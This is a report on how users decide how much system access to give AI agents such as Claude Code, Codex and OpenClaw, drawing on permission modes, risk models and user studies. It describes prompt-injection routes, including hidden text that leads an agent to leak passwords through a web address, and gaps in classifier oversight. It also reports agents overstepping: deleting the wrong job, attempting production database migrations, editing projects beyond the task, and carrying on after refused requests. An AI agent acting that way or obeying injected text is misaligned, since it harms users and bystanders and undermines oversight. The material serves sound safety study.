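# How individual users judge acceptable risk when granting AI agents broad system access

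## What users grant and what would make the risk acceptable

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, changing files or sending messages. Anyone who uses one on a personal computer has to decide how much it may do without asking first. Broad system access is permission to act across the user's files, accounts, network or command line without approval of each step. It lets the user do something else while the agent works, but the agent might delete or send something the user would not have approved.

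*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a software bug to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot suggests a fix and the user decides what to do with it, while an agent edits the code, runs the tests and records the change under the user's name, with few pauses in between. If the request is misread, the user gets a bad answer from a chatbot but may permanently lose work with an agent.

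Much of the evidence about such access concerns three products. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It came out in November 2025, and by August 2026 more than 370,000 people had starred it on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

### What an agent can reach

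The command line, or shell, is a text interface that lets a program do almost anything the user's account can do, such as install software or erase a folder. OpenClaw's security guide warns that the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use the network and, if the user connects WhatsApp, message anyone. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also lists email, calendars and other online accounts, which the agent needs the user's credentials to access.

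An agent that controls a user's browser can act as the user on sites where they are already signed in, such as a bank's or an employer's, without knowing any password. Sharing stored passwords and access keys grants even more access, because whoever holds them can use them later from another machine. OpenClaw's developers advise companies that share one agent to keep it out of personal password managers and browser profiles.

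The risk of letting an agent read files is easy to underrate, because an agent with network access can leak a document without changing any files. By default, Claude Code can write only inside the folder where the user started it, but Anthropic notes that it can read files elsewhere on the machine.

### Ways of running an agent

Products use different names for their settings, but most are versions or mixtures of the five below.

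| Way of running | What happens before an action | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | A permission prompt asks the user to allow or refuse it | Attention at each prompt |
| Standing rules | Listed actions run or fail automatically, and the rest prompt | Foresight about which commands are safe |
| Automated review | A classifier, usually a second AI model, checks it and blocks what looks harmful | Trust in a check that mostly runs out of sight |
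| Bypass mode | Almost nothing | Willingness to bear the result |
| Sandbox | An isolated environment limits what the action can touch | Setup, and more setup when a task needs something outside |

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends prompts for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. However, users accept 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, so a prompt rarely changes what happens. The high acceptance rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, since users who read every request closely would presumably accept most of them too.

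Standing rules cut the number of prompts, and their safety depends on how they are worded. A rule that lets the agent run a project's tests is narrow, but one that lets it run any Python command gives it nearly full access, because a Python program can do whatever the user can. Anthropic found that many users write such blanket rules for convenience, so someone who thinks they are approving each step may have already given the agent access to most of the machine.

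In automated review, a model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Claude Code's version, auto mode, is now the default for interactive sessions. Its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to argue for approval. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Because the second sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has since changed the model behind the classifier. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for someone who would otherwise bypass all checks, but arguably worse for someone who reads every permission prompt carefully.

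Users cannot always tell which kind of check they have. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer with little transparency. In the Claude chatbot, a setting labelled "Needs approval" sometimes let an action through without a prompt.

Bypass mode, which users turn on with a flag that has "dangerously" in its name, removes both the prompts and the reviewer. Anthropic says it "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions" and reserves it for isolated machines. The first time a user turns it on, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what follows. Once they accept, later sessions skip the dialog. A few safeguards remain, such as a prompt before a command that would erase the home folder. OpenAI's equivalent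 for Codex, "full access", has no sandbox and never asks for approval. As of May 2026, OpenClaw ran commands on the user's machine without approval prompts by default, which its developers described as intentional for a single trusted user.

OpenAI says the sandbox determines what an agent can technically do, while the approval policy determines when it must ask. The two work well together. In one of Claude Code's sandbox settings, commands run freely inside the boundary, and Claude Code asks for permission when a command needs to leave it. Anything the user places inside the boundary is still exposed, including the working folder, which a sandboxed command can delete.

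### Mistakes and prompt injection

An agent can do harm by misunderstanding a request or by taking more initiative than the user wanted. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone tries to redirect an agent by hiding text in material it will read. OpenClaw's guide calls the problem "not solved" and warns that a web page, email or attachment can carry such text even when only the owner can message the agent.

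Clearer instructions from the user help prevent mistakes by the agent, but they do little to stop an attacker, whose chances of success depend on what the agent reads and what it can access afterwards.

### The break-even risk

By a simple benchmark, granting access is worthwhile when B > p × L, where B is the expected benefit per day, p is the chance of a serious accident per day, and L is the loss it would cause. The break-even risk is B / L. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses the same product, the probability of a violation times its expected severity, to measure an agent's risk. Strictly, B and p should be measured against the next-best setting, as the time saved and the risk added.

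Suppose broad access saves a user $20 of time a day and a serious accident would cost them $5,000. The user breaks even at one accident every 250 days (5,000 / 20), or about one per working year. If the agent causes accidents less often than that, granting access is worth it on average.

If the same accident also costs other people $45,000, perhaps because the agent damaged a shared database or sent out a file of customers' details, the total loss is $50,000. The break-even risk then falls to one accident in 2,500 days, or roughly ten working years. Between those two rates, the user gains but the combined result for everyone is a loss. At one accident in 1,000 days, the user gains an average of $15 a day and the others lose $45.

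Even a rate of one in 2,500 is acceptable to everyone affected only if the user compensates the others for their expected loss. At that rate the others bear $18 a day of expected loss and the user bears $2, so the user would have to pay them $18 of the $20. Nothing in a permission prompt asks the user to do this. Losses to others are also a real possibility, since Anthropic's incident log includes an attempt to run migrations, which alter a database's structure, on a live production database.

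Automated review lowers p. In Anthropic's test, it stopped 83% of overreaching actions. If it stopped the same share of accidents, the user in the example could break even with an agent that would otherwise cause an accident every 43 days. This assumes that real accidents resemble the 52 cases in the test, which nobody has shown.

The benchmark treats access as all or nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks instead what share of actions should go unreviewed. Let a be that share, c the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Errors can spread, because later actions build on earlier ones that nobody checked, and a factor β measures how strongly. The average cost per action is then

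(1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa).

If errors do not spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review every action when the harm from an unreviewed action (h) exceeds the burden of reviewing it (c), and to review none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. With β at 1.5 and h at a little under a third of c, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. With h at 80% of c, that share drops to 8%. The formula assumes that reviewed actions do no harm, which is optimistic for a reviewer who approves 93% of the time.

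An average also doesn't distinguish losses a user could recover from and ruinous ones. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore adds a limit on the chance of a severe loss when it compares acting, asking and doing nothing. A user who could not absorb a $5,000 loss might set the limit at one in 1,000 per day. That user would refuse access if the daily risk were one in 500, even though granting it would gain them $10 a day on average.

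### Which of the numbers a user can see

The benefit is the easiest thing for users to observe, because they can notice the time they save every day. Ma and colleagues used a language model to code 73,093 Reddit posts about first-hand use of OpenClaw. People who said what they had gained often mentioned saving time and seldom mentioned a better result.

A user can partly estimate their own potential loss by listing what the agent can reach and what it would take to replace each item. With a recent backup, a deleted folder may take an hour to restore. The harm from a leaked password is harder to estimate, and other people's losses are harder still, since the user may not know who depends on a shared system or whose details are in an old email thread.

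Users have to guess the probability of harm. A run of sessions without trouble is some evidence, though weaker than it feels. In the Reddit posts, people who wrote about risk mostly described the access they had granted and said little about harm they had suffered. Of the 44,767 posts that reported an outcome, only 1,026 were about risk. Ma and colleagues counted posts, not people, and someone who lost a great deal may have stopped posting, so these figures cannot be used as an accident rate. They do suggest that users can see clearly what permissions they grant but have almost no information about how likely harm is.

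### Belief, attention and standards

Suppose a user starts out approving every action at a prompt and three months later runs the agent in bypass mode. Either the benefit has grown, in which case the benchmark supports more access, or something about the user has changed.

A user may come to think an accident is less likely than they did at first. OpenClaw's guide tells users to begin with the smallest access that works, "then widen it as you gain confidence". This advice is sound if the user's confidence reflects how reliable the agent is at the task.

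Or the user may have stopped reading the prompts, so turning them off feels like no great loss. In that case, their estimate of the odds of an accident hasn't changed, but the actual risk rose when they stopped reading, because they used to catch some errors that way.

A user's standards can also change. Their estimate of the odds hasn't changed and they still see what the agent is doing, but a risk they would once have refused now seems normal.

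Users may grant an agent more access because they think an accident is less likely, because they will accept more risk, or because they are paying less attention. Studies of behaviour easily confuse these reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have, and how tired they are. Felt risk and trust are largely beliefs, while time and fatigue affect attention. One OpenClaw user in Ma and colleagues' data was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent, but neither the user's post nor a log of permission settings would show why. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the user how likely they think an accident is and how likely it would have to be for them to refuse access, then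 check whether they can describe the last action they approved.

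## How people decide which actions to allow

Users facing a permission prompt seldom know how likely the action is to cause harm, so they rely on what they can usually see, which is the kind of action it is. They can ask whether they could undo it, how much it would affect, whether it fits the task, how private the data is, whether other people will see the result, and whether the agent is working in an isolated environment.

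### What practitioners say they allow

Software practitioners have given the most detailed account of how they use the cues. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 of them between June and August 2026, then turned the recurring themes into a survey that 115 practitioners completed. The questions about permissions went only to the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had, so the shares below are out of 107.

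| Request | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Access in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access with a clearly bounded scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Something that does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
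| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Root access (administrator control of the whole machine) | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deletion of any kind | Would never grant | 23.4% |

"More likely" and "less likely" are relative to other requests, so a respondent who is more likely to grant read-only access wouldn't necessarily always grant it. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more willing to take part.

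Far fewer respondents rule out deletion than root access, perhaps because the harm from a deletion depends on whether the user has a copy. One interviewee's agent had asked to delete the C drive, the main disk on a Windows computer. The interviewee now asks the agent to explain any proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it by hand. The interviewee also relies on backups and Git, a tool that keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes.

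People consider the setting and their trust in the tool as well as the action. In the survey, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 57.0% were more willing to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Trust in a vendor, unlike a judgment about the action, applies equally to harmless and dangerous requests from the same agent.

People outside software use similar cues. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant to share their data in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. Their decisions depended on the data and the context, and were regular enough for a model to predict with 85.1% accuracy. Participants also tended to agree with one another, but they commonly shared too much or too little, so their agreement doesn't show that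 they chose well.

### Why sending an email worried students most

Survey respondents judge requests in the abstract. For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) instead had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for the first time. Each student completed five everyday tasks in about 45 minutes and rated the agent after each one on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Stakes, as the researchers set them | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
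|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students did not judge the five tasks by stakes alone. They most wanted to be asked for approval before the email, which was also the task they trusted the agent with least. They least wanted to be asked before the assignment check, although it had the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of graded work. The gap between the two tasks was too large to put down to chance, even with 20 students.

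In the assignment check, the agent named a file and left the student to submit it, so the student could still catch an error. In the email task, it sent the message itself, and nobody could take it back. The internship comparison had the same stakes as the email, but the agent only gave advice, as in the assignment check, and students were content to let it proceed without asking.

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for the students' reaction to the email, in which users accept that the agent did the work competently but wish it had not acted without their approval. All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still said it should have stopped for review. The student expected to approve the exact wording as well as ask for the email to be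 sent.

Students also felt regret after a much smaller action. While planning the schedule, the agent saved a file they had not asked for, and 8 of the 20 were surprised to find it. The file did no harm, but the agent hadn't mentioned it.

The study is small, and its design could have produced part of the result. Every student did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, and knew that the message went to a test account. This version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing a draft, so the ratings partly reflect its developers' choice. Students also thought the agent had done worst on the email, which may be part of why they wanted a preview.

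The study also cannot show which feature of the email made people want to approve it, because the email was irreversible, another person could see it, and it might have embarrassed the student in front of a professor. A larger experiment could vary these features one at a time, for example by comparing a sent email with a permanently deleted private file. For now, the results suggest that high stakes alone do not make people want to approve an action, at least when they can check the agent's answer before using it.

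### Where the cues mislead

A cue is useful if it helps the user estimate how likely an accident is or how much would be lost in one. Most of the cues usually do this but fail in some specific cases.

Reversibility is a good guide to the size of a loss, since a deletion does little harm if there is a current backup. But Git can restore only the versions someone has saved in it, and a backup can't undo the leak of a document.

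The weakness of treating read-only access as safe is that reading can be the first step of a leak, even though it leaves nothing to undo. A web page might contain hidden text telling the agent to open a file of passwords. The agent could then put the passwords into a web address and visit it, which looks like reading another page but sends the passwords to whoever runs the site. Read-only access is safe from leaks only if the agent cannot reach anything private or has no way to send it out.

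In the survey, about 105 of the 107 respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, and about 66 would never grant access to sensitive data, so at least 64 must have given both answers. These answers are consistent if the agent can read only files without sensitive data. But by default, Claude Code can read files outside its working folder, so a user who allows it to "read" may be allowing more than they intend.

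A command's name can also make an action look safer than it is. When a request appears, 25.2% of respondents look mainly at the command or title, and 31.8% check which file it names. A developer may have run a project's test command hundreds of times, but that command runs whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have just rewritten them. If the tests now connect to the real customer database, the same command could erase it.

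**Scope** limits the possible loss if something enforces it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent had stayed within its permissions, but the user had been thinking of the narrower scope of the task.

Refusing a request doesn't necessarily narrow the agent's scope either. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex while it was fixing a bug, and it then stopped asking and carried on. Codex may have found an acceptable alternative, which is often what a user wants, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals. Someone who denies access to a file may want the agent to avoid only that file, or to avoid anything that requires its contents, and the agent can't tell which from a simple refusal.

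Checking an action's **fit with the task** is a good way to catch mistakes. If a user asks for a change to a web page and the agent requests permission to install a driver, it has probably misunderstood something. This check helps much less when an attacker tampers with the task itself. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people with agents the researchers had deliberately compromised, using nine simulated tasks that included choosing a job candidate and managing an inbox. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. In one kind of attack, a note hidden in a résumé biases the agent's recommendation. The user still gets the recommendation they asked for, so nothing looks out of place.

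**Sensitivity** is a good guide to the loss from a leak when users know where their sensitive data is. They may not know that a settings file in a coding project contains an access key, or that an old email has a passport scan attached. A request for sensitive data can also seem appropriate to the task. Wu and colleagues describe a travel-booking tool that asks for a passport number for a domestic flight. Travel tools often need passport numbers, so the user may allow the request without checking whether this trip requires one.

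**Visibility to others** leads users to consider harm to other people as well as to themselves. An email can mislead or offend its recipient, and an apology may not repair the damage. But visible mistakes are also the most likely to be found, because the recipient can reply and point them out. A wrong figure in a private spreadsheet could go unnoticed for months. A user who asks for approval only before visible actions will therefore have less protection against errors that stay hidden.

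The **environment** is the most dependable cue when it is a real sandbox, because a sandbox works even if the user misjudges the request. However, it protects only what is outside it. Some interviewees were reassured by their employer's safeguards, which could be strict limits on what the agent can reach or little more than a company laptop signed in to the company's systems. Both can sound safe when described as "controlled", but an agent on that laptop could do more damage than one on a home computer.

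### Dread, unfamiliarity and voluntary risk

Researchers studied how people judge technological risks long before AI agents existed. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social benefit versus technological risk* that societies use trial, error and correction to find an acceptable balance between benefit and accidental death, so he looked for that balance in historical accident records. He concluded that the public seemed willing to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

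Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and found that risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve rested on only three points after they left out natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two curves also crossed, so there was no constant ratio of 1,000 between them. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk are important in whether people accept it.

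That qualified version probably applies to agents. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home has chosen the risk, and may accept more of it than if an employer had installed the program. But the choice isn't always free. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of how people oversee agents, said that without AI tools "we will be behind", because others were using them. The people whose messages are in a user's inbox have not chosen the risk.

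Starr's trial and error also depends on people noticing the errors. A community can count car crashes and change its speed limits, but a user whose password leaks through an agent may never connect the stolen account with the session that caused it, and would then have no reason to change the agent's permissions.

In a 1978 study led by Baruch Fischhoff, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine scales, such as how voluntary, new and controllable the risks were. The ratings fell mostly along two dimensions. "Dread risk" covers harms that feel catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and "unknown risk" covers harms that are new, delayed or poorly understood. Later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), added harms that people cannot observe to unknown risk.

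These qualities explain much of the disagreement between the public and experts. *Rating the Risks*, from the same line of research, found that experts' judgments of risk closely followed each activity's annual deaths, while ordinary people's judgments did so only moderately. The researchers could predict ordinary people's judgments almost perfectly from ratings of dread and deadliness, together with people's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and a disastrous one.

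*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans. The ranking of the risks had changed little (a correlation of 0.83), and dread and uncertainty still explained it. Participants also tended to see voluntary risks as controllable (a correlation of 0.80). That is reasonable for many activities, because a skier chooses both to ski and how fast to go. But the user of an agent in bypass mode chooses to start it, not what it does next, so if they feel in control because they chose to start it, that feeling is misleading.

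Fox-Glassman and Weber also found no significant link between how risky people thought an activity was and how much safer they wanted it to be. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all 30 items, yet on average participants considered the current level about acceptable. Cars scored lower, but participants wanted them to be roughly five to eight times safer. Similarly, 18 of the 20 students who tried OpenClaw thought it riskier than an ordinary chatbot, yet none ruled out using it. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks.

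These findings apply only partly to agents. The older studies mainly covered deaths and risks to society, whereas a user at a permission prompt is thinking about lost files or an embarrassing message. Dread could help explain why root access and deletion stand out, since an erased disk is easy to picture. A slow leak is new, delayed and hard to observe, so it should feel risky on Slovic's second dimension. But the prompt may mention only that the agent will read a file, so the user may not think of a leak or fear one.

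Researchers also have no good equivalent of the annual deaths that experts used as their standard. To find out whether users fear the wrong actions, they would need accident rates and losses for each type of action, such as reading a file or sending an email. They could then ask users to rate the same actions for dread and familiarity and see where the two rankings differ.

### What people say and what they do

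In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 people, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. On another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least 24 respondents claimed close attention without saying that they read the requests carefully.

Survey respondents may pay attention when it matters, as 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Or they may be describing the user they would like to be. Neither the survey nor Anthropic's 93% acceptance rate is enough to determine which.

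In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could perceive AI risks, but only 2.7% correctly identified the attack they faced. Technical experts did worse than other people in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. People with what the researchers call a security mindset, who tend to be sceptical and judge for themselves, noticed attacks at a rate 39.5% higher than others, but detection was so rare overall that most of them were still deceived.

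The tasks were simulated and put none of the participants' own data at risk, so participants may have been less watchful than they would be at home. The researchers also designed the attacks to be hard to see. The results support the claim that people overrate their ability to spot a compromised agent more strongly than the claim that they would knowingly allow a harmful action.

Some evidence suggests that people approve harmful actions even when they have asked to decide themselves. In an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who could set standing rules mostly chose to have the agent ask them, and people then approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted.

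Users may approve actions without checking them closely partly because they judge the agent's work by its result. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* sometimes kept prompting and approving while checking only whether the finished product worked. One admitted to checking little of the agent's activity unless something had stopped working. Some did this deliberately to save effort on a task that mattered little, but the same person could skip checks on purpose one time and without noticing another time.

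According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts save time and are often right. But the agent may not follow its plan, and the code can pass every test even if the agent did something harmful while working on it, such as copying a password from another folder.

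## How uneventful use widens access and dulls attention

Most sessions with an agent end without visible trouble, so someone who judges it by its results will mostly see good ones. Over weeks and months, many users give the agent more access, and many look less closely at what it asks to do. Company usage records are the best evidence about access, but experiments are more informative about attention.

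### How access grows

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports on Claude Code use among people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

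Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day since September, so the 40% figure describes very heavy users. Someone who ran three sessions a week would need nearly five years to reach 750.

Anthropic published the second set of figures in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By then, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, which lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

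Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If these are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are percentages of users with a rule, about one in four active users wrote a broad one.

The growth in allow-rules may overstate how fast users are becoming more permissive. A user can write a rule in a moment of impatience, and it will still apply months later unless they delete it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that such choices "silently widen the trusted surface". Because rules persist, the share of users with one can keep rising even if people are no more willing to write one than before.

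Both sets of figures predate mid-August, when auto mode became the default, so they describe people who had to choose wider access themselves.

### Why access grows

Experienced users may have learned, correctly, that the agent is reliable at their kind of work. They may be tired of answering prompts, or they may have better models than when they started. Hardly anyone may have changed, with the more cautious people having stopped using the product.

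To see how the last explanation works, suppose 100 people start using an agent. Twenty of them always run it without approval and 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users leave, 20 of the remaining 50 users run it without approval. The rate has risen from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed a setting. Wide access could also cause heavy use, since running five sessions a day is easier without having to answer prompts.

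Following the same people over time solves the problem of dropouts. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, did this for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. The average reviewer approved 30.5% of the agents' requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

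Better models are harder to rule out as a reason for the rise in approval of agent-written code. When Yu and colleagues separated a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, experience predicted approval and the date added little. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the effects of experience and date are difficult to separate. The researchers also had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and the agents received updates during the year.

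As reviewers gained experience, their average number of comments per review also fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign that people were inspecting the code less. However, reviewers often comment on things they want changed, so better code would also lead to fewer comments. The study is good evidence that individuals become more approving, but it can't show whether that was a mistake.

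Anthropic's own data offer some support for the idea that users have good reason to trust an agent more as they gain experience with it. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These users were giving the agent more freedom and getting better results, but completing more tasks doesn't mean the agent was safer.

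If learning were the main cause, developers should give an agent more freedom on the kinds of work it does well. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and average differences between activities explained only 2.1%. So some developers seem generally permissive and others generally strict. But the remaining 70.3% could include each developer's judgments about particular activities in their own projects, which is where learning would show up.

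The breadth of the allow-rules points more clearly to convenience, since a good record on running tests is a reason to allow the test command but not every Python command. New users also ran the agent without approval in a fifth of sessions, although some may already have used other agents.

Accident reports include the same motive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts they would otherwise have faced in a session. Because the sample contains only accidents, it can't show how many users widen access for this reason without losing anything.

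Convenience therefore probably explains much of why users grant such broad access, and learning may partly explain why they grant more as they gain experience. The published figures are not enough to determine how much each contributes, but a company with usage logs could find out.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Justified learning | Users widen access for tasks the agent does well and narrow it after errors | Compare settings with the agent's error rate on each type of task |
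| Convenience | Users who face more prompts widen access sooner, even with an equally reliable agent | Randomly vary how many prompts people get for harmless actions |
| Better models | New and experienced users widen access at about the same time | Give some users a new model later than others |
| Cautious users leaving | The trend disappears among people who stay | Follow individuals from their first session, including those who quit |

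Anthropic has one piece of evidence that better models aren't the whole explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. But users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a smooth increase doesn't rule out an effect of better models.

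### What high approval rates mean

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's August figures. But they reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes how it intends to do a task before starting.

The contrast shows that users are willing to disagree with the agent. It doesn't show that they should refuse far more commands, because people often reject safe plans, for example, when they want a simpler design or realise they left something out of their request.

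Plans also give users more information to judge by. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, while most permission prompts show a raw command on a single line. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to make an informed decision. A request to run a setup script, for example, doesn't show what is in the script.

Anthropic's earlier figure of 93% dates from March. If the company counted the same way both times, refusals fell by more than half in five months. That is a little surprising, because allow-rules remove many routine commands from the prompts, which should leave a larger share of questionable ones. The agent may have made fewer bad requests, or users may have paid less attention. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they grew less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts, which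 the researchers say may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

An experiment that plants a command the user ought to refuse can settle what approval rates cannot. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if approved.

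The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
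| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have stopped only 6 more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. People refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. Those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a user who reviews prompts as these testers did is a poor backup for the classifier.

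The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The classifier probably didn't do well just by blocking a lot, since an earlier version wrongly stopped only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it used alongside other safety tests to justify the new default.

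#### Longer sessions

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue or habituation during the session could explain this drop, but not most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Many testers may have learned to click through prompts in their everyday work, or they may not have understood what the commands would do.

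Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points and do not track each person's decline. People who approve prompts without reading them can get through 50 prompts faster. If the vendor planted commands by elapsed time instead of prompt count, the late group would contain more of these people, and some of the drop would reflect a difference between the groups that existed from the start. Randomly choosing the prompt number at which each tester sees the command would remove this problem.

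#### Testers who had nothing to lose

The testers may have been less careful than they would be at home. They weren't working on their own projects, and a tester could reasonably think a command that wipes a folder was harmless in an environment built for a study, even though it would be alarming on a laptop full of family photos. They were also paid to work on a coding task, and refusing commands might have seemed to get in the way.

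The testers may have been more careful because they were professionals and knew that someone was evaluating their work. Real users face dangerous commands much less often than once a session and may be even less prepared for one. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low or too high for real use, and it would be a mistake to multiply a user's accident risk by it. Still, real users would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the classifier's 89% on these commands.

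The experiment also didn't record whether people noticed the command they approved, so someone who saw it and decided it didn't matter in a test environment counts the same as someone who never read it. Asking testers afterwards to describe the last few commands they had approved would help distinguish the two.

A browser game gives some idea of how well people spot danger when they are looking for it. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew their task was to catch them. On average they missed about a third of the threats, but only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk.

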